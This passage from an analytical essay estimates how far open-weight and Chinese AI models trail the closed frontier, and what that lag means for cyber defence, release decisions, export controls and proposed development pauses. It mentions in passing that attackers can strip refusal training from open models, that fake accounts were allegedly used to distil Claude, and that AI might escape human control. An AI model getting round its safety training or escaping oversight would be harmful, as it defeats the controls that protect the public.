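| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
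| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most on both benchmarks. The pattern had exceptions. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts, and both concern the reference point. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether to extend the new trend or the older, slower one, so Todd often chose a value in between. Todd also underestimated how quickly scores rise in the middle of a test's range. Under the simple item response formula, a model whose ability rises by one unit at a time would score 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%. Someone who extended the 7-point gain between the first two scores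 would predict 26% for the fourth.

Cotra made a similar choice between trends in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon METR had measured, about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster recent trend continued. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, within Cotra's original range of 15 to 40. But they used new, harder tasks, so their estimate isn't a fair test of the forecast.

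Forecasts for 2025 were less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for three other tests were right or fairly close, but forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that forecasters in that year's survey underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

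AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast progress, shows how much the reference point can matter. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the expected pace when measured against a trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times when the same results were measured against the trajectory on the originally published graph, which contained an error.

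Papers can exaggerate the gains from individual methods while forecasters underestimate the progress of AI as a whole, because a paper compares one method with another and a forecaster compares future models with an expected trend. In the example with ten papers, the claims exceeded the true gain of 2.6 by a factor of 11. If computing budgets also grew 4.1-fold that year, the average rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, the combined improvement in training would be equivalent to using 4.1 × 2.6, or nearly 11, times as much computing. A forecaster who expected a sixfold improvement would still have been too pessimistic.

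Much of the recent progress also comes from sources that these papers don't measure. Todd lists reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software alongside pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models alone improved performance about as much as using ten times as much pretraining compute would.

The strongest objection is about what the benchmarks represent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR says its tasks are tidier than most paid work and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across occupations, so a factor of 33 does not show that its measurements are wrong. But the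 gap is evidence against treating a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any job of that length.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If every model's horizon fell short by the same factor, the ratio between closed and open models would stay the same, but a slower doubling time would shrink it. If horizons on everyday research work doubled only once a year, a lag of 4.4 months would mean that closed models could handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as open models could, instead of 2.3 times.

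## Policy decisions that use the lag

Governments and AI companies use the lag to decide how fast to strengthen defences, whether to release a model, how tightly to restrict exports to China and how much to slow development. Each decision needs a different version of the lag, so a figure that suits one can mislead in another.

### Preparation time

AISI treats the cyber lag, which it puts at 4 to 7 months, as time for defenders to prepare. The lag begins when a closed model gains a new hacking ability and ends when attackers can download an open model with the same ability. The open model's developer cannot monitor or ban those attackers, who can often easily undo any training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

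Suppose a hospital starts replacing vulnerable software the day the closed model appears, and the work takes five months. The hospital finishes three months early if the lag is eight months, one month late if it is four, and two months late if it is three.

The hospital should plan around the shortest plausible lag in hacking, because the first open model with the new ability ends the preparation time, however long the average lag is. Suppose lags for new hacking abilities are normally distributed, with a mean of six months and a standard deviation of two months. If the hospital allows itself six months, it will be late half the time. To be ready nine times out of ten, it has to finish in about 3.4 months. Even that may not be enough if the hospital has to prepare for several abilities. If there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of arriving sooner than 3.4 months, the chance that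 at least one arrives that early is 41%.

Planning for the shortest lag costs more and isn't always worth it. Installing a security update early does little harm, but shutting down a useful service four months too soon might do more. If acting too early is as harmful as acting too late, the median lag is a better guide.

The lag for AI in general is a poor substitute for the lag in hacking, and vice versa. AISI warns that its results provide no evidence about other capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions cyber capabilities in the text but not in the headline.

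Preparation time also depends on who can use the closed model. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability when Z.ai announced it in mid-August, the restricted group with access to Mythos Preview had about 130 days to prepare. Everyone else had about 67 days, counted from the public release of Fable 5, and could use only a filtered model.

Past lags do not predict when open models will match a particular jump. Suppose open models trail by 8 points and gain 2 points a month, a lag of four months. If a closed model then jumps by 12 points, the gap grows to 20 points, and open models would need ten months to close it at their old pace. But they may not keep to that pace, especially if the jump came from a technique that others can copy. The best open-weight score on ExploitBench rose by roughly 22 points within about a month, when GLM-5.3 followed Kimi K3.

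When an open model catches up, it may also be much cheaper to run. On security tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model.

### Marginal risk and the comparison model

When a developer considers releasing a model, the lag enters through marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models already allow:

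marginal risk = risk with the new model available − risk without it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set its highest risk level at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which means asking what people could already do without the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's July 2024 report on open weights measured marginal risk against closed models and other existing technology.

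The choice of comparison model can greatly change the answer. The table uses GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% on ExploitBench. The scores come from different testers, so the differences between them are approximate.

| Comparison model | Its score | GLM-5.3's difference |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, open, June 2026 | 21.4% | +33 points |
| Kimi K3, open, July 2026 | 32% | +22 points |
| Mythos 5, closed | 78.0% | −24 points |

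A reviewer who still used GLM-5.2 as the baseline in August would blame GLM-5.3 for 11 points that Kimi K3 had already added, which would make the release look riskier than it is. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 causes the opposite error, because GLM-5.3 then seems to add nothing. But Anthropic can monitor people who use Mythos 5 and cut them off, while nobody can do that to someone running GLM-5.3 at home. For misuse, the relevant comparison is the best model that an attacker could already use without those controls.

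The lag matters most when a company considers publishing the weights of a leading closed model. Publication brings the danger forward by however long other developers would otherwise take to release an equally capable open model, whether that is three, four or eight months. This calculation requires a forward-looking estimate of the lag, but most published estimates are backward-looking.

A short lag would also make OpenAI's clause relevant sooner. If open models without comparable safeguards matched a closed model after three months rather than eight, OpenAI could consider relaxing its requirements five months earlier.

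Always using the newest comparison model can also mislead reviewers, because it hides how small gains add up. If five open models in a row each raise the best hacking score by 5 points, every release looks like a small step, but the total gain is 25 points. Reviewers therefore also need to compare each release with a fixed older model to measure the total change.

### How far China is behind

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, they reject the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity.

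Their main example is the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). They cite an American developer's September finding that this model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. The finding seems to come from Fasano and colleagues' study of GLM-5.3, which compared the type of ability the models had, not how good each was at it.

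The five-month figure also depends on the end date. The lag would be about four months if counted to GLM-5.3's announcement and a little over six if counted to Barry's October estimate, so the chairmen's figure is not evidence that the lag was shorter than Barry found. Their warning is still reasonable for defenders, who need to plan for an early arrival, but five months would be a poor estimate of the gap between the two countries in AI as a whole.

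Congress has heard very different figures for the American lead over China in AI. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, an earlier investigation of DeepSeek put the lead closer to three months than to the "often-cited 18 months". In testimony to the same committee in April 2026, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

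Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A small percentage gap doesn't necessarily mean near-parity, because percentages have no fixed relation to months. The 2025 edition used ratings from Chatbot Arena, which work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. If the 2.7% comes from the same kind of rating, it would be about 40 points on a score of 1,500, and voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that 56% unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6%. A 40-point gap would be a lag of four months if the frontier rose by 10 points a month, or eight months if it rose by 5.

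People often treat the lag between China and the US as the lag between open and closed models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presents Mozilla's comparison of open and closed models as one between Chinese and American models. The two lags are easy to confuse while the best open model is Chinese and the best closed model is American. They differ further down the rankings, since Raschka put the leading Chinese open model 93 days behind the frontier and the leading American open model 177 days behind.

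The chairmen propose developing American open models as replacements, but a company that switched from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon Ergo on 3 December would have gone back 84 days on Raschka's measure. The chairmen also found that the US had no competitive open alternative at the price and performance companies wanted. Amazon released Ergo's weights 11 days after they published that finding, which already needs to be checked against Ergo.

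For many companies, though, a few months' difference in capability matters less than price. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US, partly to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. A model that does this well will still do it well after a better one appears. Michael Horowitz makes a similar argument in the Council on Foreign Relations article on DeepSeek V4, where he says he thinks the more important contest is over which country's AI the world adopts.

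### Export controls and distillation

In the same article, Chris McGuire credits chip export controls with helping the US gain a seven-month lead, and argues that closing loopholes would lead to an advantage "measured in years, not months". *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic also urged tighter controls in July, but because Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap. Both want stricter controls, although McGuire treats the lead as holding and Anthropic treats it as shrinking.

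The size of the lag can't show whether export controls on chips work, because that depends on how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could buy chips freely. A three-month lag might mean that the controls had failed, or that there would be no lag without them. An eight-month lag might exist even without controls.

The debate over distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) lacks the same baseline. Horowitz describes allegations that DeepSeek used more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million interactions to extract abilities from Claude. If true, this shows a large effort, but not how many months it saved. Jessica Brandt suggests sanctioning companies that do this and restricting trade with them. The case for punishing fraud doesn't depend on whether the lag is three months or eight, but any claim that sanctions would add several months to the American lead needs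 evidence about how much distillation helps.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

The lag also affects how much American companies think they can slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that pacing AI development could give companies time for safety work without giving up the American lead (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law, including a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend (quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström, 2026).

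The table subtracts one full wait from each estimate, counting a month as 30.4 days. This is right only if the wait delays American companies by its full length and doesn't delay Chinese companies at all.

| Estimate | Lag in days | Left after 60 days | Left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out | 64 | 4 | −26 |
| Raschka, 3 December | 93 | 33 | 3 |
| yaroslavvb | 103 | 43 | 13 |
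| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | 122 | 62 | 32 |
| Mozilla | 134 | 74 | 44 |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 without ties | 182 | 122 | 92 |
| scaling01, from trend lines | 185 | 125 | 95 |
| Epoch AI, China since 2023 | 213 | 153 | 123 |
| CAISI | 243 | 183 | 153 |
| Private tests in the 17-benchmark analysis | 243–304 | 183–244 | 153–214 |

Some of these figures compare open models with closed ones and others compare China with the US, so they are not equally relevant. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that the lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A 90-day wait would reduce a lead of that length (182 to 365 days) to between 92 and 275 days, and would leave less of a shorter lead.

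A single wait would probably lose less time than is assumed in the table. Researchers could continue with older models and could still use the new model for safety work, at least if the law followed Anthropic's voluntary version. Chinese developers who learn from American models' outputs might also slow down if those models were released later. Stronger private models may make the real American lead longer than the lead measured from public models.

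But the wait would apply again to each significantly better model. If only a third of each 90-day wait became lost time, each wait would shorten the lead by 30 days. If Chinese developers kept their pace, three waits would use up nearly all of a 93-day lead, and eight would use up nearly all of a 243-day one. Nobody has measured what fraction of a wait becomes lost time, so even with a better estimate of the lag, we would not know how many waits a country could go through before losing its lead.

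The rule also depends on the baseline used to judge whether a model has "significantly greater capabilities". If the agency compared every model with one from a year earlier, almost any new model might trigger a wait. If it compared each model only with the one just before it, a company could make many small improvements without ever triggering one.

Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of 14 days, and Parekh reports that it has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is 45% of a 93-day lead but only 17% of a 243-day one. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If other companies did the same, the published lag would shrink as open models caught up with the public frontier, even while private models kept improving.

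Critics disagree about whether the proposals go too far. Häggström calls the 14-day wait inadequate. Even if AI took six more generations to escape human control, and each wait stopped all progress, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. With the proposed legal wait, the same calculation gives 360 to 540 days. Häggström would rather Anthropic stopped building such systems. Leavy (2026) makes the opposite objection in a response to the September plan titled *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

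*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports a different complaint from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the rules and small ones can't. Parekh describes the law as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of this objection. That limit also makes the lag part of the law, since someone would have to decide whether a company three, four or eight months behind is "near".

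Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead covers, how large it is and how long it will last. The table is not enough to answer these questions, because a 90-day lead on a general index might be much longer or shorter in military use, where it also depends on manufacturing, energy and the people who use the system.

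### Decisions that do not depend on the estimate

Published estimates of the lag range from about two months to ten, and some decisions are the same across that range. A hospital that needs a year to replace its oldest systems will finish too late on every estimate, so it should start now and protect those systems in other ways in the meantime. A hospital that needs two weeks to install an update has enough time on all of them if it starts promptly. The exact figure matters mainly for work that takes between two and ten months.

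AISI's advice to defenders also holds across the range. AISI repeats the UK National Cyber Security Centre's call to invest in basic security and use AI for defence. Much of this protects against attackers who use existing models or none, so it is worth doing even if open models never catch up.

Governments should test strong open models for dangerous abilities as soon as the models are released, whatever the average lag, because a single model can arrive sooner than average. Developers should treat the publication of weights as permanent, whether their models are three months behind the frontier or eight.

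Companies that use open models also need to know which ones they run and how long each would take to replace. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. If a security flaw or a new law forced DoorDash to switch, the work could take that long no matter how far the model was behind the frontier.
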